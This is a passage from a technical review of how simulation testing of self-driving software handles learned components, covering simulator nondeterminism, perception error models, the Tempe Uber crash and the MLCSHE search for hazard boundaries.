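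Chance and colleagues tested the simulator, CARLA, without the self-driving software. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes through a junction. Their positions still deviated from the average path by up to 59 cm, mostly after collisions or when the computer was heavily loaded. Before any collision, and with the load at 75% or less, the deviation stayed below 1 cm. A collision could also disturb an uninvolved car five seconds later.

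Newer experiments show the same pattern. Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA run five times with the same traffic seed and got two different driving scores for the whole route, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, so a tester who checks only whether the car collided would get the same result every time. Stopping each run at the first collision, as Chance and colleagues recommend, removes this source of variation.

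Timing is another source of variation between identical runs. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs of the same simulation with sensor noise and 30 without. The results varied even without noise, because the programs run asynchronously and their computing times differ. Removing the noise reduced the standard deviation of one steering-error measure by a factor of 2.8, and so its variance by a factor of about 8, which means that sensor noise caused roughly seven eighths of the variance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations and image rendering as other possible sources.

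A deviation of a centimetre rarely turns a comfortable pass into a crash by itself, but in a closed loop the component's response can make it grow. Osikowicz and colleagues ran TransFuser++, a newer version of TransFuser, ten times on each of 128 CARLA scenarios. The number of violations varied between runs in 40 of the scenarios (31.3%). At one four-way stop, the car sometimes got through safely, sometimes got stuck and sometimes hit another car. They suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions led to the different outcomes.

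Osikowicz and colleagues attribute all of this instability to the simulator, because they froze the network's weights and controlled its randomness. Those controls show that the differences began in the simulator, but they don't explain why the differences grew. Replaying the car's recorded commands would separate the simulator's contribution from the driving system's. If the replays stay within a centimetre while some live runs end in safe passes and others in crashes, the simulator supplied only the first small disturbance and the driving system amplified it. Some instability does come from the simulator alone. In the most unstable scenario, the car drove through a barrier every time, but a faulty collision sensor reported anything from zero to five collisions.

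Watching recordings can also help rule out simulator faults. Amini and colleagues watched the repeats of 40 unstable tests and found only one with physically impossible events, in which the streets disappeared. In 11, a vehicle behaved erratically, for instance by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, the driving was ordinary but the repeats ended differently.

### Randomness and unrecorded details

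Some learned components are random by design: given the same input, they draw one of several possible plans. Bulat and colleagues observed this with a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, a simulator whose repeated runs they found to be identical to the last bit. They ran X-Mobility, a learned navigation policy, five times at each of several gaps. Among gaps wide enough for the robot, it passed cleanly in 23 of 40 runs between slabs and 11 of 35 between stacks of cartons. Neither 23 nor 11 is a multiple of five, so in each set the policy must have succeeded in some runs and not in others at one or more gaps, and the simulator could not have caused that variation. Fixing the policy's seed would have made each run repeatable but hidden the other possible plans.

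Details missing from the scenario description can look like randomness too. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians appeared. Two runs with the same settings can therefore contain different traffic, and a tester who records only the settings would mistake the effect of that traffic for variation within one scenario.

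To measure the effect of one such detail, the type of object, Bulat and colleagues placed 14 different objects at the roadside, each extending half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 m free. TFv6 stopped instead of passing the vending machine in two of three runs, and did the same with the plastic chair, but it passed the other 12 objects every time. Four of the six drivers tested passed every object cleanly in every run. The type of object thus seems to affect TFv6 specifically, although three runs per object are too few to be sure. If the scenario recorded only the width of the obstruction, TFv6 would appear to stop unpredictably in about a tenth of runs.

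### Replacing or retraining the component

A new component can make the results of the last test campaign obsolete, although it does not cause variation within a single campaign. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two learned planners on the same dangerous scenarios, in which a crash was avoidable. They ran each planner four times per scenario and counted a failure if the car caused a collision or left the drivable area.

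| Scenarios | Flow Planner | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 64 with a braking car ahead, from the nuScenes driving data | 42% | 11% |
| 82 with a braking car ahead, from the CommonRoad collection | 57% | 28% |
| 62 in which a car cuts in and brakes, from nuScenes | 58% | 15% |

A tester who measured Diffusion Planner's 11% failure rate and then installed Flow Planner would underestimate the new failure rate almost fourfold. Refining the scenarios would not correct this, because both planners faced the same scenarios. The ratio between the planners' failure rates also differs between the rows, so no single correction factor can convert one planner's results into the other's.

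Drivers can differ even more at a single decision. When the corridor between the parked cars was too narrow, three of the seven drivers in Bulat and colleagues' experiment stopped in all 12 runs, and two never stopped. For a similar reason, SDC-Scissor's predictions became less accurate when Birchler and colleagues trained the tool on one driving program and used it on another.

Further training of the same component can also reverse a result. Bulat and colleagues fine-tuned X-Mobility on driving through gaps between slabs and other warehouse goods, then tested it on the carton stacks, which it had not seen in that training. Counting only clean passes through passable gaps would show a clear improvement, from 11 of 35 runs to 35 of 35. But at gaps too narrow for the robot, where the original policy had stopped in all 15 runs, the fine-tuned one never stopped.

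Retraining can affect test results even when only the random seed changes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), training runs of the same method produced driving agents with catastrophe rates from 8% to 50% on easy roads and from 0% to 48% on hard ones. Each rate comes from 50 deterministic episodes in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. With so few episodes, part of the spread depends on which ones the tester happened to choose.

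A tester can measure evaluation noise by evaluating the same trained weights more than once. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this for agents in a small grid world. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between training seeds for a network with memory and 37% for one without. Most of the difference between seeds was therefore real, but a comparison based on one evaluation per seed would have exaggerated it.

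### The case for a fuller scenario

There is a good argument that none of this requires a separate variable for component behaviour. If a trained network runs on faithful sensor data and the tester fixes every random seed, its outputs follow from its inputs. Let z stand for everything that affects a run but is missing from u, such as the lighting, the textures, the sensor noise and the seeds. The component behaviour is then b = h(u, z), and the verdict is

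V(u, b) = V(u, h(u, z)).

Once the scenario includes both u and z, nothing is left to vary. On this view, variation within scenarios means that the description is incomplete and should be completed. The law of total variance supports this approach, because recording an extra detail w can never increase the average variance within scenarios: E[Var(V | u, w)] ≤ E[Var(V | u)].

Testers have built setups in which repeating a scenario gives the same result. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 200 MetaDrive scenarios ten times each with a small neural-network driver, and each scenario produced the same verdict and vehicle paths every time. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that evaluation on the driving benchmark NAVSIM is deterministic for a given trained model. Three retrained versions of the CLOVER planner scored within 0.02 points of each other, at about 94.5. Retraining therefore need not change the average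 score much, although scores on individual scenes could still have changed.

Another advantage of a fuller scenario is that the real component produces every behaviour in the test, so testers don't have to check whether a behaviour is possible. Developers can also reproduce each violation, and they learn more from finding that the car will not drive past vending machines than from finding that it stops in a tenth of runs.

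The argument is strongest when a few recordable details explain most of the variation, as the type of object may do for TFv6. It is weaker when z consists of millions of pixel values. In the braking example, countless combinations of glare, texture and noise could delay a detection by half a second. Searching them for the harmful ones is hard, whereas the delay d is a single number that is easy to vary. Fixing the seeds doesn't help either, because it selects one value of z and the system will encounter others on the road, so an estimate of the violation probability still has to average over the values of z.

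Faithful sensor data is also hard to produce in simulation. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping network on the same 70 m road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. Searching with two simulators at once raised this to 70%. A complete description of the simulated scene therefore determines what the component does in that simulator, but the component may behave differently on the road.

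The tester can find out which remedy suits a particular system by adding the most plausible details to the scenario, one at a time, and repeating the split after each. If a few of them reduce the within-scenario share from 88% to, say, 5%, the fuller scenario is the better remedy. If the share barely changes, and the tester has ruled out the simulator as the cause by replaying outputs, the component's behaviour needs its own variable.

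## Representing component behaviour so that it can be sampled

To sample behaviour alongside scenarios, a tester needs a description of b that a program can generate and pass to the rest of the car. Estimating a violation probability also requires p(b | u). The tester can write the component's output sequence directly, draw it from a statistical model of the component's errors, collect it from several trained versions of the component, or generate it by running the real component on simulated sensor data.

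| Representation | Realism | Coverage | Cost | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free output sequences | No guarantee | Every output that the encoding allows | Cheap runs, but an enormous space to search | Verdicts still hold if the rest of the car stays the same |
| Perception error model | As good as the fit | Only the kinds of error in the model | Labelled recordings, then cheap runs | Verdicts still hold, but the probabilities need a new fit |
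| Several trained versions | High if the sensor data is realistic | Only the versions that the tester has | Training and running every version | The spread between versions may carry over |
| Real component on simulated sensor data | Depends on the simulated data | Whatever the component does on the inputs tried | Rendering every frame | The tester has to repeat the runs |

### Writing the outputs directly

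A detector that produces ten outputs a second produces 100 while an obstacle is in view for ten seconds. If each output either reports the obstacle or misses it, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sequences, even ignoring errors in position or class. Testers therefore use a shorter encoding, as Sharifi and colleagues do in their search. For example, a single gap in detection can be described by its start and length, which leaves 5,050 sequences. This encoding excludes flicker, in which the obstacle disappears and reappears several times.

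A free sequence is not constrained to be realistic. A search may find that the car crashes when the detector misses a bus straight ahead in daylight for ten seconds, which no reasonably good detector would do. The tester can limit the size of the errors, as worst-case analysis does, but still has to show that the component could produce them.

In return, the verdicts survive retraining, as the hazard boundary does, provided the planner and the brakes stay the same.

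Letting the tester choose a learned component's outputs freely also requires conventional software between that component and the vehicle's controls. If a single network maps camera images to steering commands, the tester can steer the car into a wall and learn nothing about the network. A perception error model similarly needs a point in the system where perception outputs a list of objects.

### Fitting a perception error model

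A perception error model replaces the sensors and the perception software. It receives the true list of objects from the simulator and returns a list that the car might have perceived. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

PEM(W) = W + E,

where W is the true world and E is the error. The simulator doesn't have to render any images. Innes and Ramamoorthy, who used such models to study rare failures of emergency braking, argue that photorealism is unnecessary if the planner's input contains the same distribution of errors as in reality.

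The detector can miss an object or report one that does not exist. It can also give an object the wrong position, size or class. Tracking software, which links detections of the same object over time, can lose an object and treat it as new when it reappears.

The first step in building the model is to choose scene facts that predict these errors and are available in the simulator. Piazzoni and colleagues used the object's position relative to the car and how much of the object was visible. They divided the area around the car into cells of 30 degrees by 10 m and combined each cell with four levels of visibility. They left weather, object size and class for later work.

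The next step is to pair those facts with recorded outputs. Piazzoni and colleagues replayed nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They then paired each object's true position, which the nuScenes annotations give twice a second, with a detection no more than 10 m away. The choice of limit changes the model, because a badly placed detection counts as a position error under a loose limit but as one missed object and one false detection under a tight one.

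Fitting comes down largely to counting. In each cell, PEM uses a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the detector found it one step earlier:

P(missed next | missed now) = (misses followed by a miss) / (all misses).

Suppose recordings contain 100,000 frames of pedestrians 40 to 50 m ahead. The detector misses the pedestrian in 1,000 of them, and in 900 of those cases it also misses the pedestrian in the next frame, so the estimated probability that one miss follows another is 0.9. For detected objects, PEM draws errors in distance and angle from a bell-shaped distribution. In total, the model has seven parameters for each combination of cell and visibility. Many combinations have little data, so the method moves each estimate towards those of neighbouring cells. A cell with no data gets the average of its neighbours' estimates, which is a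 reasonable guess, but the tester has no evidence for it.

To check calibration, the tester compares the model with recordings that were not used to fit it. Among objects with a predicted 90% chance of detection, the real detector should find about 90%. Gap lengths need a separate check. In the pedestrian example, the 1,000 misses form 100 gaps, and the chain predicts that 13 or 14 of them last at least 20 frames. If 30 of 100 new gaps lasted that long, the model could have the right miss rate but produce too few long gaps. The 100,000 frames provide only 100 gaps as evidence of how long misses persist.

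Piazzoni and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model is valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. They suggest comparing the size and distribution of the simulated errors with those of the real system as an easier but weaker check.

### Driving with modelled errors

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted models for three sensor set-ups and ran Apollo with each in the SVL simulator. They repeated every combination of scenario and model 500 times and treated a distance below 1 m as seriously as a collision. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 m.

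| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slow car drives ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

With the camera model, Apollo detected the pedestrian about as often as with the other two models. It failed because large position errors hid that the car and the pedestrian were on course to collide. A test that varied only missed detections would not have found this problem. The slow-car scenario produced both safe and unsafe runs, even though only the modelled errors varied. Adding the slow car to the pedestrian scenario made Apollo drive more slowly, which led to fewer close encounters. Where all 500 runs were safe, the result only shows with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe runs is below about 0.6%.

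When a developer retrains the detector, the tester can often reuse such runs by reweighting them, as in importance sampling. In the braking example, suppose a new detector halves the average delay from 0.2 s to 0.1 s. Each old run with delay d then gets the weight

10e^(−10d) / 5e^(−5d) = 2e^(−5d).

A crash with a delay of 0.5 s now counts as 0.16 of a crash, and the old runs give the new detector's crash rate without new simulations. This fails if the new detector makes errors that the old model could not generate.

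### Errors that last

A detector that misses 1% of frames may be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the misses cluster. If frames are independent, the probability of missing a given 20 frames in a row is

0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, it is

0.01 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³.

Both detectors have the same miss rate. At ten frames a second, 20 frames last two seconds, in which the car in the braking example travels 40 m. With the obstacle at 40 m, the car crashes if the detector misses just the first eight frames. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁶ if misses are independent and about 0.5% if they are clustered. A simulation that samples each frame independently would practically never produce this crash.

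The probability that one miss follows another also depends on the time step. If the clustered detector is sampled twice a second, that probability is about 59%, because some gaps end between samples. A tester who applied this figure ten times a second would underestimate the probability of a 20-frame gap by a factor of about 3,000. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, use a continuous-time chain in which misses begin and end at rates per second, so the model does not depend on the frame rate. They add random measurement noise and derive a condition under which the average squared error in the car's motion, for instance in its distance from the car ahead, stays bounded, although this does not rule out a crash in a single run.

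Position errors can also persist. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore includes a bias of limited size in addition to noise and sudden jumps. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the tracker averages 20 frames, the average is typically off by 0.11 m when the errors are independent and by 0.37 m when successive errors have a correlation of 0.9. Assuming independence can therefore understate the error in averaged position, but it can also overstate the error in speed. At ten frames a second, independent errors make an object's apparent speed wrong by about 7 m/s from one frame to the next, compared with about 2 m/s for the correlated errors. PEM draws position errors independently at every step, apart from a constant bias in each cell, so its camera results may partly reflect this choice.

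*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) describes a way to generate both kinds of persistence for testing trackers, by removing detections in unbroken stretches and switching each object between a few fixed box errors, with new noise added in every frame. *Shift & Drift* (2026) reports a similar effect for noise in the car's own motion. Planners partly corrected independent noise, but correlated noise built up into a drift that planners trained by imitation could not recover from.

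### Changing labels and the Tempe crash

A perception system can detect an object early and still fail to give the planner the information it needs. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's records to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

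| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
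| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Each time the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions, so it had no record that the woman was moving across the road. It registered an emergency 1.2 s before impact and then, by design, delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

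An error model with only two states, detected and missed, would treat most of this sequence as correct. To reproduce the sequence, the tester has to sample a series of classes, with a chance of switching at each step. The tester must also feed the modelled outputs into the system upstream of the tracker, because the harm came from how the tracking software handled a change of class.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had made many other changes by then, so this does not show how much the lost history contributed. Piazzoni and colleagues describe a perception error as the leading cause of the crash, but the NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and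 the system because she was distracted by her phone.

Some newer systems pass on a probability for each class instead of a single label, so the tester has to sample those probabilities too. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compares closed-loop driving with different methods of forecasting traffic. With eight-second forecasts, a method that uses class uncertainty scored 0.79 and the established Trajectron++ scored 0.55. A much simpler baseline scored 0.72, so class uncertainty alone probably does not explain the gap.

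### False detections and linked errors

PEM adds errors only to objects that exist, so it never produces a false detection. Tests that use it can therefore miss most of the harm that perception errors cause. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares one planner's decisions at 1,440 recorded moments when it is given the objects a low-compute detector would report and when it is given those a higher-compute detector would report. The choice of detector changed the planner's safety score at 45 of those moments, but at only 6 with false detections removed.

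False and missed detections also need different measures. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates false detections by how much braking they cause while they persist, and missed objects by the hardest braking they require. A model that produces the right number of false detections but ends each one after a single frame would therefore understate how much braking they cause.

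Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, fitted a neural network that generates false detections as well as misses and errors in position, orientation and speed. It takes all the objects in a scene and a road map, and produces a complete set of detections. A set of random numbers, z, determines the pattern of errors. During training, one part of the network uses the real detector's output to find values of z that reproduce it. Another part learns to predict the distribution of z from the scene alone, so testers can draw new errors without the real detector's output.

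Because the network processes the whole scene, errors can be linked. For example, a camera-based detector may report the same car twice at different distances along the camera's line of sight. Earlier models that handled each object separately could not reproduce such duplicates.

Hanselmann and colleagues imitated three camera-based detectors and measured how much each imitation's precision differed from the original's. For the detector DETR3D, the difference was 0.038 with EMPERROR, 0.052 with the best of the simpler models and 0.082 with fixed random noise. Removing EMPERROR's inputs for false detections raised its difference to 0.051, so these inputs account for nearly all of its advantage in precision over the best simpler model. EMPERROR reproduced DETR3D's position errors much better than the simpler models did, but it reproduced orientation errors slightly worse for two of the three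 detectors.

They then searched for values of z that would make a learned planner's next three seconds of driving end in a collision, keeping each random number within three standard deviations of its mean. For the detector BEVFormer, the share of scenes with a planned collision rose from 3.36% to 6.20%, an increase of 85%. The increases for the other two detectors were 65% and 75%. In a comparison with DETR3D, the errors that caused collisions were typically no larger than the detector's real errors.

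The search picks the most harmful errors it can find, so the 6.20% is not an expected crash rate. A pattern that pushes many of the random numbers towards their limits at once can be very rare, even if each number is plausible by itself. The planner also could not correct its plan in the next frame. EMPERROR generates errors for one moment at a time, so drawing new random numbers for every frame of a closed-loop run would again treat frames as independent.

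### Several trained versions

Training the component several times gives the tester behaviour from real networks, without an error model, but it is difficult to get enough versions. If one in twenty retrained versions behaves dangerously in some way, a set of five will include at least one such version only 23% of the time. *MOVER* (2026) reports closed-loop results for three training seeds on 220 routes each, so its 660 runs per method cover only three samples of what training can produce.

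Using existing detectors of different designs takes fewer resources. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on the same simulated approach to a stop sign at 30 mph. They required an average confidence of at least 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and measured sensitivity by the disagreement between detectors. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. The car kept a constant speed whatever the detectors reported, so the study tested perception but not whether the car would crash.

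Disagreement between designs also differs from the spread between retrained copies of one design. Agreement between the five detectors can be misleading because they all learned from the same image collection and so may fail on the same inputs.

Each version also needs repeated runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of learned robot arms, found that the same trained policy scored differently on a second test. Training seeds also mattered, and for one type of policy they mainly affected whether the arm started moving at all.

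If the tested versions behave alike, the next one trained in the same way probably will too, though a change of training data or design weakens that inference. How long a recording stays useful also depends on what the tester records. In some end-to-end systems, perception passes on internal numerical features instead of boxes. Retraining changes what those numbers mean, so recorded features may not stay valid, whereas a recorded box keeps its meaning. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares ways to keep the driving policy working after perception is retrained, including retraining the policy and inserting a small adapter.

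### The real component on simulated sensor data

Testers can extend the scenario to include varying lighting, textures and sensor noise, and run the real component on the resulting simulated images or lidar data. The component then produces false detections, duplicates and changing labels without anyone having to model them, but some of these errors may be caused by flaws in the simulated data.

Some newer simulators reconstruct scenes from recorded drives with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured shapes. The images look realistic from viewpoints close to the recorded ones. But in a closed-loop test, the vehicles leave their recorded paths, and the tested car's cameras may face sides of other vehicles that the recordings don't show.

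Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, measured how much this affects a test. Their method replaces the partial reconstruction with a complete vehicle generated from a single recorded image. They ran GTRS-Dense, a camera-based planner, in nine scenes with three manoeuvres by the other vehicle and two settings for each. The planner, the starting positions and the boxes used to detect collisions stayed the same.

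| Rendering of the other vehicle, same reconstructed background | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| Partial reconstruction (Street Gaussians) | 12 of 54 (22%) |
| Complete vehicle from Asset Harvester | 30 of 54 (56%) |
| Complete vehicle from TRELLIS | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| Complete vehicle from RECAST | 34 of 54 (63%) |

The partial reconstruction and RECAST differ by 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26 to 56). All three complete vehicles gave similar results, so the missing surfaces probably matter more than the method used to fill them in. A tester using the partial reconstruction would have blamed the planner for many collisions caused by poor rendering of a car. But nobody ran the same manoeuvres on a real road, so 63% may not be the right figure either.

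Smaller errors can accumulate without causing a crash. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) compares a car's path with and without perception running on reconstructed sensor data. When another vehicle cut in, the 90th percentile of sideways drift was 0.04 m without perception and 0.99 m with it. A drift of one metre is enough to cause a collision when passing another vehicle on a narrow road.

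Generative models can also create the images. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) describes a plugin for the nuPlan traffic simulator that generates new camera images after each action by the planner. It checks whether vehicles in the images appear where the simulator placed them, but this check does not detect misleading textures. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) points out that the most recent standards work on such simulators sets no criteria for accepting their results as safety evidence.

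The tester must rerun the tests after retraining, whatever the source of the images. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reduces this work by turning a known failure into a family of related scenarios. Rerunning the family after an update shows whether the failure has persisted, weakened or disappeared.

A tester can measure part of the rendering error by running the component on recorded images and on re-rendered images of the same moments, then comparing the outputs. This works only for viewpoints that a camera has recorded, but the problem in the RECAST experiment came from unrecorded viewpoints.

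## Searching scenarios and behaviours together for the boundary of safe operation

A tester who can set a detector's outputs directly can also have a search program choose both the outputs and the scenario. Sharifi and colleagues built such a program, MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), to map the hazard boundary.

Their case for searching scenarios and behaviours together rests partly on the criticism that sampling methods, including neural bridge sampling, vary only the scenario and ignore the different ways a component can behave in it. This criticism is too strong when the goal is to estimate a crash rate, because runs with the real network already include its variation. It does hold when the goal is to map the boundary of safe operation, because those runs show only the outputs that the current network happens to produce. They would miss, for example, a late detection that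 only the next version will make.

### Two populations

Each test in their experiment has 29 settings. Seven describe the scenario: the curve and length of the road, the start and end points, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. The other 22 describe the behaviour. The detector can report up to two objects, and each object takes 11 settings: a label (vehicle or pedestrian), the times at which it appears and disappears, and the four edges of its bounding box at each of those times. The box moves in a straight line between the two times. Sharifi and colleagues first let the search choose a new box at every time step, but the reported objects then moved around at random.

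This encoding cannot represent an object that flickers in and out of detection, or one whose label changes partway through, as it did in the Tempe crash. It also allows at most two detected objects. A real detector on a busy street reports far more, so every behaviour in the search would miss most of the traffic there.

MLCSHE uses cooperative co-evolution, which Potter and De Jong proposed in 1994. This method splits a problem into parts and evolves a separate population for each, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm would treat the 29 settings as one individual and evolve a single population. In MLCSHE, one population contains ten scenarios and the other contains ten behaviours. A scenario can't be scored on its own, so the program combines it with a behaviour, simulates the pair and scores the result.

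Splitting the problem helps because the program can try a promising scenario with many behaviours, and a promising behaviour in many scenarios, though the number of possible pairs stays the same. Each scenario and each behaviour gets the score of its best pair rather than an average. In the braking example, a delay of 0.5 s is harmless when the obstacle appears at 70 m but lies exactly on the crash line at 35 m. An average over all distances would make this delay look uninteresting, and the program would drop it.

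### A boundary made of probabilities

Safe and unsafe runs are not sharply separated in CARLA, so Sharifi and colleagues call a region unsafe if the share of its pairs that lead to a violation exceeds a threshold probability p_th. The hazard boundary is the edge of such a region. They leave the choice of threshold to experts in the application and use 10% in their experiment.

MLCSHE estimates how close a pair is to this edge from the pair's neighbourhood, meaning all pairs within a fixed distance of it. The distance runs from 0 to 1. It is the average of the share of categorical settings, such as the weather, that differ and the difference in numerical settings, such as box positions, relative to their range.

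The boundary depends on the neighbourhood's radius and the threshold. Suppose a car approaching an obstacle 40 m away crashes if the delay exceeds 0.75 s, and the neighbourhood contains all delays within 0.1 s of a given delay. At a delay of 0.67 s, the neighbourhood runs from 0.57 to 0.77 s, and 10% of it lies above 0.75 s. The 10% boundary is therefore at 0.67 s, which leaves a margin of 0.08 s before the crash limit. Halving the radius would halve the margin. Sharifi and colleagues do not state their radius, so the margin in their map is unclear.

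MLCSHE runs no extra simulations to fill a neighbourhood. It counts the pairs that it has already simulated there. If k of n runs ended in a violation, the estimated share is p̂ = k/n. A share based on a few runs is unreliable, so the program computes a 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for small samples and small shares:

[p̂ + γ/2 ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + γ/(4n))] / (1 + γ), with z = 1.96 and γ = z²/n.

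The fitness of the pair is the distance from p_th to the farther end of this interval, divided by the larger of p_th and 1 − p_th. Lower values are better.

Suppose 4 of 40 neighbours are unsafe and the threshold is 0.1. Then p̂ = 0.1 and γ = 0.096, and the interval is 0.135 ± 0.095, or about 0.04 to 0.23. The upper end is farther from the threshold than the lower end, at a distance of 0.131, so the fitness is 0.131/0.9 ≈ 0.145. Because the observed share equals the threshold, the whole score comes from uncertainty. If 40 of 400 neighbours were unsafe, the fitness would fall to 0.037.

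When neighbourhoods are small, the formula has the awkward effect of scoring a pair surrounded by safe runs better than a pair that appears to be right on the boundary. If none of the 40 neighbours is unsafe, the interval runs from 0 to 0.088. Its lower end is 0.1 from the threshold, which gives a fitness of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111, a better score than the pair on the boundary gets. The pair on the boundary scores better only when there are more than about 60 neighbours.

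### One generation of the search

The program starts with random scenarios and random behaviours. It also keeps an archive for each population, a short list of members that serve as partners for everyone in the other population. Each generation then goes through six steps:

1. The program pairs every scenario with every archived behaviour, and every behaviour with every archived scenario. If an archive is too short, it adds random partners until each member has a minimum number of pairings.
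2. It simulates every pair that it has not run before and records whether the car broke the requirement.
3. It recalculates the fitness of all pairs simulated so far, because new runs can fall into old neighbourhoods.
4. It gives each scenario and each behaviour the fitness of its best pair.
5. It rebuilds each archive from the best member and up to two random ones, which must differ from the others by at least 0.4 on the distance scale.
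6. It breeds new members. Small random groups compete to become parents, the settings of two parents are mixed, and random changes follow. A repair step fixes bounding boxes that fall outside the image, and the archived members join the next generation unchanged.

The archives reduce the number of simulations needed. In the first generation they contain the whole populations, so ten scenarios and ten behaviours make 100 pairs to simulate. When each archive holds three members, populations of the same size make at most 60 pairs.

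When the simulation budget runs out, the program keeps only pairs whose fitness is below a closeness threshold. It then removes pairs until any two that remain differ by more than a distinctness threshold. Sharifi and colleagues call the remaining pairs distinct boundary solutions and compare search methods by how many each one finds.

### The experiment with Pylot

They tested the method on Pylot in the CARLA simulator. Pylot's components communicate through timestamped messages (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021), so a tester can replace the obstacle detector's messages without changing the rest of the software.

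The car had to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. This distance was short because the car often had to queue at traffic lights, where a longer minimum would have produced false alarms. The requirement covered no other kind of accident, so a behaviour that made the car hit a pedestrian would count as safe by this measure.

Sharifi and colleagues found no earlier method for the same problem, so they compared MLCSHE with random search and an ordinary genetic algorithm. They ran each method ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run. One simulation took around five minutes, and the whole experiment took more than 1,800 hours.

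The table gives the average number of boundary solutions at a distinctness threshold of 0.1. The second column gives the range that the Wilson interval must stay within, and the third gives the smallest number of runs in the neighbourhood, including the pair itself, that makes this possible. Both columns follow from the fitness formula.

| Closeness threshold | Range for the unsafe share | Fewest runs needed | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
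|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1% to 10.9% | about 4,260 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 7.3% to 12.7% | 475 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5% to 14.5% | 165 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1% to 19% | 35 | 166.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0% to 23.5% | 13 | 247.5 | 82.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.20 | 0% to 28% | 10 | 315.4 | 94.1 | 19.0 |

At a closeness of 0.10, MLCSHE found 2.5 times as many solutions as the genetic algorithm. When each MLCSHE search was compared with each genetic search, MLCSHE found more in 97% of the pairs. At 0.05 the two methods did equally well, and at 0.03 only the genetic algorithm found any solutions.

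The Wilson interval explains these reversals. For a closeness of 0.03, the interval has to lie within 2.7 percentage points of the 10% threshold. That takes at least 475 runs in one neighbourhood (with 46 of them unsafe, for example), which is more than a third of the budget, and 585 if exactly 10% are unsafe. The genetic algorithm can meet this condition because it tends to converge and produce many similar pairs, whereas MLCSHE's archives force it to spread out. A closeness of 0.01 takes between 4,260 and 4,610 runs, over three times the budget, so no method could have reached it.

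Sharifi and colleagues also attribute the result at 0.03 to the genetic algorithm's focus on one region. They argue that its 12 solutions cover too little of the boundary to be useful for monitoring a car. This is reasonable, since a monitor has to detect many kinds of danger. A developer who wants to locate one stretch of the boundary precisely might still prefer the genetic algorithm.

The comparison also depends on how much of the budget the methods have used. MLCSHE's first generation uses 100 runs on all possible pairings, so it has no advantage during the first tenth of the budget. From about a fifth of the budget onwards, it is usually well ahead. The genetic algorithm soon levelled off, while MLCSHE was still finding new solutions at closeness thresholds of 0.05 and above when the simulations ran out.

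### What the counts measure

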